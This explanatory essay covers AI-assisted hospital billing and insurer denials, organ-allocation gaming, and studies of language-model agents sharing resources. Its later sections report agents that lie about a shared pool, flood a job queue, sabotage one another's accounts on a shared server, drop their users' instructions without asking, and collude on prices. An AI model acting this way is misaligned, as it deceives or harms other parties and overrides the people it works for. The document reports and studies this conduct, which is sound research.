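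The team therefore looked for a diagnosis whose usual treatment would also appear on the bill. They chose postpartum anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells after heavy bleeding in childbirth, which doctors often treat with a blood transfusion. They then split the hospitals into two groups: those where the diagnosis had become at least 30 per cent more common, and the rest.

| Share of maternity admissions | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
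|---|---|---|
| Fast-rising hospitals: anaemia diagnosis | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Fast-rising hospitals: transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anaemia diagnosis | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The fast-rising hospitals started at about half the rate of the others. Roughly half of their increase would have brought them level, and that part could come from correcting incomplete records. The rest took them well past the other hospitals, with few extra transfusions to match.

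One Blue Cross insurer checked patients' charts at a hospital system with one of the steepest increases, where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 per cent of maternity admissions. Fewer than a fifth of the cases met the clinical criteria, so if the audited cases were typical, less than 5 per cent of the system's maternity patients had the condition. This is the study's strongest evidence of wrong codes, because the auditors compared bills with medical records. But it covers only one system, which was an extreme case, and the insurer used its own obstetrician.

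The larger sums come from *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher...*, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's press release for the March study. The release estimates that $663 million of inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending nationwide "may be tied to" more aggressive, AI-enabled coding. The inpatient figure is a national projection, according to Becker's *BCBS study*. The study covers only inpatient claims, so it does not support the outpatient figure, which is more than twice as large. Sources also differ on the period covered by the smallest sum, the $22 million extra cost of the anaemia code. Wennberg and colleagues give that amount for the whole period they studied, whereas the association's web article, *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, gives it for one year.

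The September analysis estimated that more intense inpatient coding added $942 million in costs over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Niasse (2026) reports in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* that $653 million of this came from secondary conditions. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55 per cent between early 2023 and late 2025, and diagnoses of excess acid in the body by 33 per cent. The association says treatment did not increase to match. For example, more patients were diagnosed with anaemia, but transfusions did not increase.

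The $942 million is less than $5 a year for each of the more than 100 million people the association's insurers cover. Labour and supplies still account for more of the increase in health costs than AI does, according to Fortune (2026). But nearly 70 per cent of the insurers surveyed by the consultancy PwC named providers' use of AI for notes and coding as one of the three main trends raising costs, according to *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher* (Olsen, 2026).

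### How far AI is responsible

Neither figure measures what AI did. Wennberg and colleagues infer its role from the timing of the increase, surveys of hospitals and press releases about new software. Digital Health Insights points out that the March study does not identify which AI tools, if any, the hospitals used.

The association looked separately at hospitals that had announced their use of AI, or whose vendors had announced it. At one of them, the complexity rating rose by 6.7 per cent after the announcement, compared with 0.9 per cent at other hospitals in the same state. It's hard to draw conclusions from a single hospital. The association then looked for the same pattern at hospitals nationwide, but a sudden rise in coded complexity can have other causes, so it is poor evidence that AI caused it.

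The timing also only partly supports the insurers' case. The study treats 2022 and 2023 as a baseline before hospitals had adopted much AI. Yet at the hospitals with the largest increases, the complex share had already risen from 46.8 to 54.2 per cent by the end of 2023, more than half of the total rise. Either some of these hospitals adopted AI early or something else was raising the share. Government auditors had found a sustained shift towards more severe billing codes in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, between 2014 and 2019. AI may well have accelerated this older trend, but the study can't separate AI's effect from it.

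The insurers also have an interest in the answer. The association and some of its member insurers own Blue Health Intelligence, which did the March analysis, and BenefitsPRO (2026) suggests that employers and their plan administrators could use the results to counter hospitals' claims that patients are sicker. Razia Hashmi, a vice president of the association, has conceded that some of the change may be correct coding. She considers "technology-enabled upcoding" more likely, according to Muoio (2026), in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*. Upcoding means billing for a more serious condition or service than the facts justify.

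### What hospitals and billing companies reply

The American Hospital Association (AHA) calls the accusations unsubstantiated. In *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026), published a month before the September analysis, it argues that hospital patients really are sicker because the population is ageing, chronic disease is more common, and simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics. It cites a rise of about 5 per cent between 2019 and 2024 in hospitals' case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick patients are. But this index is calculated from the hospitals' own billing codes, so it would rise whether patients became sicker or hospitals coded more.

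The reply about anaemia is more convincing. Shawn Stack of HFMA, an association for health-care finance staff, argues in its *Payer study* (2026) that the absence of a transfusion "does not invalidate the diagnosis", because doctors treat many cases with iron, medication or monitoring. A hospital that began recording its milder cases would show the pattern Wennberg and colleagues found, with many more diagnoses but hardly any more transfusions. This explanation works less well for the audited hospital system, where most of the cases did not meet the clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

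Companies that sell billing software say that their tools correct years of under-documentation and that the billing system is at fault, as LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. HFMA also describes a study by the consultancy Trilliant Health of six hospitals and health systems that had announced their use of ambient scribes. Their office visits shifted towards higher-priced codes, but Trilliant thought fraud unlikely because unrelated health systems would have had to conspire with each other or with the software companies. That reasoning seems too generous, since hospitals with the same software and financial incentive could all drift towards higher codes without conspiring.

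The health economist Hannah Neprash told a conference that the explanation is probably a mix of more complex care and higher spending on the same care. Her view fits the anaemia figures well.

The Peterson Health Technology Institute observes that even perfectly accurate coding could raise costs. The price of each tier is based on records from a time when hospitals missed many secondary diagnoses. Suppose an insurer pays 100 for a simple stay and 150 for a complex one. If a fifth of patients have complications but hospitals record only half of them, the average payment is 105. If AI finds the rest, the average rises to 110, although no code is wrong and no patient gets more care.

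More accurate codes are still useful because they direct more money to hospitals whose patients need more care. If the insurer in this example lowered both prices by about 4.5 per cent, it would again pay 105 on average, but a larger share would go to the hospitals with the sickest patients.

### Denials and downcoding

Insurers also use software to pay less. Before giving many treatments, a doctor needs the insurer's agreement, called prior authorisation. Insurers use AI to sort these requests and help staff decide them. After treatment, an insurer can refuse the claim or pay it at a lower level than the hospital billed, which is known as downcoding. The Peterson Health Technology Institute describes insurers that automatically adjust unusually complex claims or compare a doctor's billing with that of similar practices. The American Hospital Association complains that insurers often do this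 without looking at the medical record, then reverse the decision when the hospital appeals.

*AI as Administrative Infrastructure* (Rediger, 2026) describes a class action alleging that a large insurer used an algorithm to deny 300,000 claims within weeks, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. According to Stateline, insurers say that AI makes their work more efficient and that they monitor it for errors. In Becker's *Where payers stand in the 'AI arms race' with providers*, an executive at the insurer Angle Health says that a person reviews every claim flagged by AI before the company processes it. This is some reassurance, although a review lasting only 1.2 seconds would also meet that standard.

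AHA also accuses private insurers of exaggerating illness in Medicare Advantage, where the government pays them more for members who appear sicker. It cites an estimate by Congress's Medicare advisers that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these insurers in 2025, far more than any sum the Blue Cross studies attribute to hospitals. This doesn't make the hospitals' codes right, but it does suggest that the incentive matters more than who the principal is, since insurers respond to it much as hospitals do.

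### How often patients appeal

Most patients accept an insurer's denial of a claim. In 2024, insurers on the federal marketplace, where people buy their own cover, denied 19 per cent of claims for in-network care, according to an analysis by the health-policy research group KFF reported in Word & Brown's *ACA Plans Denied 19% Of In-Network Claims In 2024*. Patients appealed fewer than 263,000 of about 85 million denials, and 34 per cent of those appeals succeeded, according to KFF figures quoted by Likelier. Appeals therefore reversed about one denial in a thousand.

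KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7 per cent. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of these denials, and 80.7 per cent of the appeals overturned the denial. *Prior authorizations are variable across ACA marketplace plans* (2026) reports that marketplace insurers denied 18 per cent of standard prior-authorisation requests in 2025 and overturned 43 per cent of appealed denials.

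The share of Medicare Advantage denials that are wrong is probably lower than the four in five reversed on appeal, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. But about 3.6 million denials were never appealed. If even one in ten of those would have been reversed, appealing them all would have added 360,000 reversals to the roughly 380,000 that occurred.

AI could bring many of these cases forward. Fight Health Insurance, a free website created by the software engineer Holden Karau, drafts an appeal from a patient's denial letter. The contest model is most misleading when such an appeal overturns a wrong denial, because the effort isn't wasted.

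If patients appealed every Medicare Advantage denial, insurers would have nearly nine times as many appeals to consider. They might read each one less carefully or leave more of the work to software, and appealing could then help a patient with a strong case less than it does now.

### Whether AI has reduced the cost of disputes

Disputes over prior authorisation show the clearest signs of escalation so far. Several participants in the Peterson Health Technology Institute's workshop described "bot wars", in which automated systems on both sides multiply the messages about a single request. One provider said that "bots don't get tired of asking questions", so the queue of requests to review keeps growing. The workshop report concludes that AI may have made each organisation's work cheaper but has not reduced the system's overall cost. The contest model predicts this result when both sides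 automate, but the evidence is mainly testimony from people in the industry, and nobody seems to have counted the messages.

Each round of a request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30, according to estimates in the same report. At those rates, one round for all 53 million Medicare Advantage requests would cost between $3.2 billion and $4.2 billion. Some of this spending is useful, because prior authorisation may reduce medical and drug spending by as much as 5 per cent, partly by preventing treatment that patients don't need.

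The insurer UnitedHealth expects to save nearly $1 billion in 2026, and the hospital company HCA about $400 million, according to PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*. Adding these figures together could overstate the total saving. Software that replaces clerical work lowers costs overall, but when an insurer saves by refusing a payment, the hospital or the patient loses the same amount.

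AI can also prevent disputes. The pharmacy-benefit company Optum Rx and the Cleveland Clinic tested a system that checks a request against the insurer's rules at the time of prescribing. Optum reports 88 per cent fewer appeals and 68 per cent fewer denials for missing information. These are the company's own results from a pilot, so they are weak evidence, but the mechanism makes sense because both sides start with the same facts and have little reason to send more. Rediger argues that AI could reduce administrative waste this way across US health care, provided that payment rules reward it. At present, both sides can profit from escalation even as total costs rise.

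Mehmet Oz, who runs Medicare, expects AI to raise health-care costs before it lowers them. He said in September 2026 that AI will "turbocharge" billing in the short term but will be worth it in the long run (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

### Who loses when a hospital bills more

A payment from an insurer to a hospital is a transfer. If a hospital adds a code and receives another $3,000, the insurer loses the same amount, so total welfare changes only by the effort of adding and checking the code. The hospital might spend the money on nurses. The $942 million therefore doesn't measure harm to other patients, which can be established only by tracing the later effects of the payments.

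Patients bear some of the cost directly: one who pays 20 per cent of the bill owes another $600 when the bill rises by $3,000. Most of the rest reaches them through premiums, since insurers set next year's rates to cover what they expect to pay. A higher premium is mostly a transfer from everyone with insurance to the hospitals that bill more. It also reduces welfare when people drop their insurance or put off treatment because of the price. This probably happens to some extent, but the Blue Cross studies do not measure it.

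Insurers' countermeasures can also harm other patients. Suppose two hospitals each bill 100 for the same care, and one starts using AI and bills 110. The insurer can't tell which bills are inflated, so it cuts all payments by 5 per cent. The hospital with AI then gets 104.5 and the other gets 95. The insurer pays 199.5, almost the same as before, so the second hospital's loss funds the first one's gain. The Peterson Health Technology Institute warns of this effect and notes that providers without AI tools are more often small, rural or independent. Such a hospital might close a ward, and its patients would then lose care because another hospital adopted AI. This outcome is plausible, but the institute says that the effect of the cuts is not yet known.

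A fixed budget ties one hospital's gain much more directly to the others' losses. If ten hospitals bill the same amount and share a budget of 100 in proportion to their bills, each gets 10. If one inflates its bills by 20 per cent, it gets 11.8 and each of the others gets 9.8. If all ten inflate their bills by 20 per cent, each gets 10 again, and all have done extra paperwork.

Parts of the US system behave somewhat like this. Medicare introduced finer severity tiers in late 2007, and hospitals responded by recording more diagnoses. In January 2013 Congress ordered Medicare to recover $11 billion by lowering rates for hospitals in general, not only those whose coding had changed the most. Medicare also reduces the risk scores of all Medicare Advantage plans by 5.9 per cent to offset intense coding, so even plans that code cautiously are paid less.

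Whether one patient's AI agent harms another therefore depends heavily on who bears the extra cost. In the treatment fund, the four other patients go without treatment if A's claim succeeds, whereas with a commercial insurer the same claim might add a fraction of a cent to each member's premium.

### Organs for transplant

Donated organs resemble the treatment fund more closely, because an insurer can't buy another liver by raising premiums. Doctors who exaggerate a patient's illness to secure an organ therefore harm someone else on the waiting list, who may die.

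In a US survey that Matthew Wynia and colleagues published in 2000, 39 per cent of doctors said that in the past year they had at least sometimes exaggerated a patient's condition, changed a billing diagnosis or reported symptoms the patient didn't have, to get insurance to cover care. Many of them presumably thought that only the insurer would pay. On a transplant list, exaggerating one patient's condition can deprive another patient of an organ.

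Until March 2002, a liver patient in the United States could get a higher place on the transplant list by being in intensive care. In a 2010 paper, the economist Jason Snyder found that after this rule ended, the use of intensive care fell most sharply in areas where several transplant centres competed for the same livers, and that patients' health did not suffer as a result. Both findings suggest that some centres had been putting patients in intensive care to move them up the list, which used beds and staff without increasing the number of livers. In 2003, three Chicago hospitals paid to settle federal claims that they had exaggerated the condition of liver patients in this way.

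The new rules ranked patients by a score from 6 to 40, calculated from three blood tests. This made manipulation harder but still possible. One of the tests measures creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, so the formula assigns the maximum creatinine value to anyone who has had dialysis twice in the past week. Falsely reporting dialysis for a patient with healthy kidneys therefore adds about 13 points to the score.

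Doctors did this in Germany, which used the same score. From 2012, investigators found false reports of dialysis and other manipulation at several transplant centres, including Göttingen and Leipzig. A court acquitted the Göttingen surgeon of attempted manslaughter in 2015, and Germany's highest criminal court upheld the acquittal in 2017 because he had not intended the patients he passed over to die. Each time, another patient had very probably missed out on a liver, but it was hard to identify that patient or find out what had happened to them.

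The damage may have gone beyond the patients who lost their places. The number of deceased organ donors in Germany fell from 1,200 in 2011 to 876 in 2013, a drop of 27 per cent. Other causes may have contributed, but many people thought the scandal had discouraged donation. If so, doctors who tried to get more livers for their own patients left fewer organs for everyone.

Rules for ranking patients can also change how doctors treat them. In October 2018 the United States began giving higher priority for heart transplants to patients who needed certain temporary devices, such as a balloon pump inside the aorta. William Parker and colleagues reported in 2020 that transplant centres then used these pumps more often and relied less on the high-dose drugs that had earned priority under the old rules. Some of the patients may have needed the pump anyway, but competition for donor hearts exposed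 the others to the risks of an invasive device.

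## Experiments with language-model agents that share a resource

Hospitals, insurers and transplant centres decide for themselves how hard to compete for money or organs, and their software mostly carries out those decisions. To learn what AI agents do when they decide how much to take, researchers put language models in charge of simulated resources, such as a fishing lake or an energy reserve. Most of these experiments use self-play, in which all the agents are copies of one model. The agents often run the resource down, and selfishness only partly explains this, because many of them do badly for themselves too.

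### GovSim's fishing lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that several later studies have adapted. In its fishery task, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The agents then see and discuss everyone's catches, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit.

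If each agent catches 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and the lake refills. If each tries to catch 12, the lake starts the second month with 80 tons and the third with 40, which the agents then catch in full. Their total catch is 160 tons, whereas catching 10 each would have brought in 600 over a year. GovSim's other two tasks, sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

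The instructions explained the rules without encouraging either greed or restraint. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models that are now old, with five runs of each task, and counted how often the resource lasted 12 months. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, at 53 per cent of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 47 per cent and GPT-4-turbo at 40 per cent. With more than half of the models, the resource never lasted that long. Some, including Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3-70B, emptied it in the first month of every run. Each agent then got 20 units on average, but would have got 120 if all the agents had shown restraint.

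Even a selfish agent would prefer 120 units to 20, so many agents probably didn't foresee the results of their choices. When Piatti and colleagues asked the models to choose a catch on their own, outside the simulation, none chose a sustainable amount more than about 30 per cent of the time. The models that did better on such questions also made their resources last longer in the simulation.

The best-known result comes from Piatti and colleagues, who told each agent, through a sentence added to its memory, that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. They based the sentence on universalisation, the moral test of asking "What if everybody does that?" Resources then lasted four months longer on average, and each agent's total take rose by 29 units. But the sentence also gave agents the sustainable amount, which they otherwise had to work out, so some of the gain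 may have come from the number rather than the moral reasoning. Testing a version with only the number would have separated the two effects.

Discussion also helped. Among the four most successful models, agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22 per cent more than those that could. But the cooperation was fragile. After four GPT-4o agents had shared a resource for three months, a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent.

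### One agent with more power than the rest

Newer models do better in a similar game, at least when all the agents are equal. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave four copies of a model a shared pool of $120. Each agent could take up to $30 a round, and whatever remained then doubled, up to a limit of $120, so taking $15 each was sustainable. Five of the six models in Borah's main results, including GPT-5 and o3, kept the pool going for 12 rounds in all five runs.

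Part of the improvement comes from an easier task. GPT-4o, which failed in almost half of its GovSim runs, also had a perfect record in Borah's game, where agents earn from what they leave as well as from what they take. Taking another $3 earns an agent 1 point but lowers the score of all four agents by 0.75 each, so the taker gains only 0.25. In GovSim, an agent keeps the full value of every extra fish and loses only through smaller catches later.

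Borah then let one agent choose last, after seeing what the others had taken. A "boss" had the usual limit of $30, while a "king" could take everything left in the pool. In a final version, the king also told the others how large the pool was and could lie about it.

| Runs in which the pool lasted | Four equals | With a boss | With a king | With a king who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
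| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A king gains little by emptying the pool. If the other three take $15 each, a king who takes the remaining $75 earns 25 points and ends the game. Taking $15 every round would earn 20 points a round, or 240 over the whole game. With five runs per cell, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the overall drop is too large to be chance. A company's agents would be in a position like the king's if they had priority access to a shared service, and good behaviour among equals is weak evidence of how they would act there.

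### Selfish and collective strategies in large groups

Asking a model for a decision every round takes too much computation for large groups, so Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked for a complete strategy instead. A model described its strategy in words and then translated it into a short program, and the programs played against one another. People may use assistants in a similar way, giving general directions and leaving the individual decisions to the software.

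Willis and colleagues used three small, fast models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Half of the instructions asked for a selfish strategy, or used a similar word such as "opportunistic", and the rest asked for a collective one, or used a word such as "altruistic". There were 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in all. The programs couldn't communicate and saw only how many of the others had cooperated in earlier rounds.

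They played three games, each lasting 20 rounds:

- In the public goods game, each player keeps 1 or pays it into a pot, which doubles and is then shared equally among everyone.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 if at least half of the players give up 1.
- In the common-pool game, each player takes either half or all of an equal share of a stock, and what remains regrows. The stock recovers fully if everyone takes half and disappears if everyone takes all.

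In the public goods game, players in larger groups have less incentive to contribute. A player gets back half of what it contributes in a group of 4 but about 3 per cent in a group of 64, although the group as a whole still gets back twice the contribution.

For each model, Willis and colleagues mixed selfish and collective strategies in every proportion, in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They scored each group's total payoff from 0 per cent (the lowest possible) to 100 per cent (the highest). In the public goods game, the scores of Claude and GPT groups fell sharply once the share of collective strategies dropped to around 40 per cent, and GPT groups with a selfish majority scored close to zero. Gemini groups scored well even when every strategy was selfish, largely because Gemini's selfish strategies were much more likely to start by cooperating.

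Gemini did much worse in the common-pool game. Its groups of four scored well with any mix of collective and selfish strategies, but in groups of 64 even purely collective strategies reached only 50 per cent. Claude and GPT groups scored highly at every size if all their strategies were collective, and lost more welfare as selfish majorities grew larger. Gemini would therefore have ranked as the safest model for sharing a resource in a test with four agents, but below the others in a test with 64.

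In the collective risk game, groups did best with roughly equal numbers of selfish and collective strategies. Only half of the players need to contribute, so purely collective groups gave up more than necessary. An agent that acts for the group's benefit can still waste effort if it can't find out what the others are doing.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could switch assistants. Each user had one of the three models and either a selfish or a collective instruction. After four games, each user compared payoffs with one other user, chosen at random, and was more likely to copy that user's model and instruction if they had earned more. A few users also switched at random. After 2,000 such steps the population had settled into a pattern:

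| | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare score, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare score, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

A score of 4 per cent in the public goods game means that players earned about 1.04 a round when they could all have earned 2. Small groups did better because chance sometimes puts collective users together. If half of all users are collective, one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of collective users, and they earn so much that other users copy them. A group of 64 collective users would almost never form. In nearly every large group, selfish members earn more than collective ones, so the selfish approach spreads even as everyone's payoff falls.

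The pressure to copy was mild. A user switched 50 per cent of the time when the other user had earned the same, and 52.5 per cent when the other's score was higher by a tenth of the full range. When Willis and colleagues made users respond more strongly to differences in score, the collective share generally fell further. The simulation assumes that users know what others earn and care about nothing else. People who are loyal to a product, or who dislike the idea of a selfish assistant, would slow the decline and might stop it.

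### An energy reserve for four households

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had agents run four households that share an energy reserve. Each household needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and has a surplus of 7.25 kWh during the day, which it can store in its own battery or add to the reserve. That leaves the four households a combined 11 kWh short each night. They can draw on the reserve, switch off some appliances or buy expensive power from the grid.

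The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and regrows like the fish stock described earlier, fastest when it is half full. The experiment kept demand at 11 kWh and varied only the speed of regrowth. The reserve could replace 13.75 kWh a round at the fastest setting and 9.17 kWh at the slowest.

Each agent had instructions to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasted. The instructions explained that the reserve was finite and that heavy use would reduce its future capacity for everyone, including the agent itself, but they included no request to preserve the reserve or to cooperate. The agents couldn't communicate, and they didn't know that each run lasted 24 rounds. Each model played ten runs at each setting.

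The main measure was the reserve gap, the average percentage by which the reserve fell short of its fastest-growing level:

| Demand compared with peak regrowth | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 110% | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 120% | 39% | 46% | 58% |

The agents maintained the reserve when it could meet all their needs and depleted it when it couldn't. At the scarcest setting, 29 of the 30 runs ended with the reserve practically empty, on average between rounds 14 and 20. Small cuts in use would have prevented this. The shortfall was less than 2 kWh a round, so each household could have covered its share by cutting about half a kilowatt-hour from its 10 kWh.

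During the first 12 rounds at that setting, the GPT agents together requested 1.04 times what the reserve could replace at its peak, the Grok agents 1.11 times and the Gemini agents 1.48 times. The GPT and Grok agents requested less than the full 11 kWh, so they did economise, but not enough. The Gemini figure probably overstates how much its agents overused the reserve, because it doesn't subtract what they put in during the day. Their reserve also lasted longer than that of the Grok agents, who requested less.

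The immediate harm was modest. Even at the scarcest setting, the households bought only 2 to 4 per cent of their energy from the grid over the 24 rounds. But almost all of those purchases came in the second half, and the households had used up nearly all of the reserve's future value, because an empty reserve in this model doesn't regrow unless someone adds energy to it.

### Why the reserve results point to short-sightedness

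The depletion doesn't look like a classic tragedy of the commons, in which users gain from overuse even when they foresee the damage. In the calculation described earlier, purely selfish households with a discount factor of 0.95 preserved the reserve at every setting to protect their own later supply.

The language-model agents had much the same selfish objective but still depleted the reserve. Their results resemble those of selfish households with a discount factor between 0.90 and 0.92. At 0.95, a household values electricity ten rounds from now at 60 per cent of electricity tonight, and at 0.90 it values it at only 35 per cent. The agents therefore failed their own principals as well as the other households. Making them either give weight to their neighbours' interests or plan better for their own households might have helped.

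The comparison doesn't explain why the agents behaved as they did. Each round they saw the current state of the reserve but no record of earlier rounds, so they couldn't watch it decline, which may have caused some of the short-sightedness. Or each agent may have drawn heavily because it expected the others to do the same. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues looked for only one equilibrium at each discount factor, so their calculation doesn't rule out this second explanation.

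When the agents could reason for longer at the scarcest setting, Gemini's reserve gap fell from 46 to 10 per cent. Grok's hardly changed, and GPT's rose from 39 to 46 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini's improvement suggests that its agents had failed to think the problem through, but this does not explain the gaps for the other two models.

### A flooded queue and a contested server

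Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a worse failure. Researchers asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote background programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

The incentive is the same as in the contest for a fixed prize. Making another request takes an agent almost no effort, and the agent that asks most often is most likely to get the next free place. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "competitive resource overreach" for cases like this, in which agents together request more than the limit allows even though a workable division exists. In monopolisation, by contrast, a few agents capture most of the resource, as Borah's kings do.

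The two numbers measure wasted requests more clearly than lost work. If the system could have run thousands of jobs, the excess requests blocked useful work, but if it could never have run more than 117, the agents lost only the effort of sending and handling the requests. The result also comes from a single run. One program asking 30 times a second would send 2.6 million requests in a day, so it wouldn't take many agents to reach the total.

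Anthropic blames such failures partly on how alike the agents are. In another experiment, 30 agents started work on a shared software project at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch the same name. When agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment.

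In a further experiment, three copies of a Claude model controlled the same server. Each was told to rewrite the server's program in a different language, so at most one could succeed, and none knew at first about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Without being asked to by any user, they began to sabotage each other, for example by disabling each other's accounts or repeatedly shutting down each other's programs.

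With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of the 120 runs per model either ended with one agent forcing the others out or didn't end at all. With the newer Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked out the rest. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare the speed of their programs, and the losers gave way. This avoided a long fight, but two of the three agents abandoned their users' instructions without asking them.

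### Sellers that cooperate against their customers

In Anthropic's pricing games, by contrast, the agents cooperated too well. Between three and eight agents sold the same product, which each could buy for 10, and each was told to maximise its own profit. In this type of game, called Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competition should push the price down to about 10.

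When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Without a direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. The test is how far the price stays above 10, not whether prices match, because competing sellers also end up charging the same amount.

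Most of what customers lose in such a game goes to the sellers. But if the price rises from 10 to 13, a customer who values the product at 12 stops buying, and no one receives the 2 that the customer would have gained. Anthropic didn't measure these losses.

The sellers who colluded on prices restrained themselves for one another's benefit, much as successful fishers do in GovSim. Whether such restraint is good depends on who else it affects. A test that adds up only the participating agents' payoffs would give these sellers a high score.

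### Whether more capable agents overload a resource less

GovSim suggested that more capable models look after a shared resource better. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion for a resource with fixed capacity. Four agents repeatedly decided whether to request one unit from a system that could supply two. They couldn't communicate, but they saw how many agents had made requests in recent rounds. An agent gained a point if it made a request when there was room or held back when the system was overloaded, and otherwise lost a point.

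Larger models, such as GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 53.8 per cent for smaller ones, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. If every agent had decided by tossing a coin, the rate would have been 31 per cent. Mori and Johnson suggest that capable agents draw similar conclusions from the same history and so make their requests at the same time.

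The coin toss is a demanding standard, however, because a selfish agent wouldn't follow it. If the other three each request half of the time, an agent wins 50 per cent of rounds by requesting and only 12.5 per cent by staying away. If all four choose at random, they are in equilibrium, with none able to gain by changing its odds, when each requests about 65 per cent of the time. The system is then overloaded in 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models come close to that equilibrium, so only the larger models' additional overloads need a special explanation.

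There is also reason to doubt the figure for the larger models. An overload requires requests from at least three of the four agents, so if 72.5 per cent of rounds were overloaded, the average agent must have contributed to an overload in at least 54 per cent of rounds. Yet Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from the large-model runs in a category that averaged only 21 per cent. They acknowledge that the runs also differed in the agents' personalities and in how randomness was added, so model size may not explain the difference.

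*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) argues that the effect of more intelligent agents depends on how scarce the resource is. Seven agents competed for between one and six places. The simplest group caused the fewest overloads when there were places for fewer than about half of the agents, but groups with varied models that adjusted their behaviour did better when places were plentiful. However, the agents in the simplest group made requests at random with a probability set to match the capacity, which the other agents never learned, so the group's success shows the value of knowing the capacity more than the value of simplicity. The other groups used models with at most 410 million parameters, far smaller than those in today's assistants.

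More capable agents don't necessarily cooperate better, even when nothing is scarce. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told ten copies of a model to maximise the group's revenue by sharing information, and agents lost nothing by sharing. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50 per cent. Across eight models, general ability had no clear relationship with performance.

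Capability probably helps most when the hard part is working out how much a stock can yield. It may help less when agents must avoid all doing the same thing at once, because a better prediction helps little if every other agent acts on it too. Borah's results don't show a simple trend with capability either, since as king, GPT-4o preserved the pool in every run and GPT-5 never did.

### How much depends on the set-up

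Small changes in wording can affect agents' behaviour more than the incentives do. In a game with one unit of capacity and three agents, Mori and Johnson found overloads in 25 per cent of rounds when the instructions described every agent as cautious, and in 89 per cent when they described every agent as optimistic. Willis and colleagues chose the word "collective" to encourage cooperation in their common-pool game, but all three models responded with strategies closer to the selfish ones than to those for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". The models may have processed the word as a description of the group's resource instead of an attitude.

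Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, tested agents built on four small open models in a one-round game about pollution. The agents played an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen. In some scenarios, each player earned the most by polluting or making the equivalent choice for its role. When the instructions described the roles' motives, the agents almost never settled on that outcome, even when they were given a full table of payoffs. When the agents saw the payoffs without the descriptions, the two Qwen models reached it 65 to 90 per cent of the time, but the Llama and Mistral models still didn't. An agent that seems public-spirited in a simulation may therefore only be acting out its assigned role.

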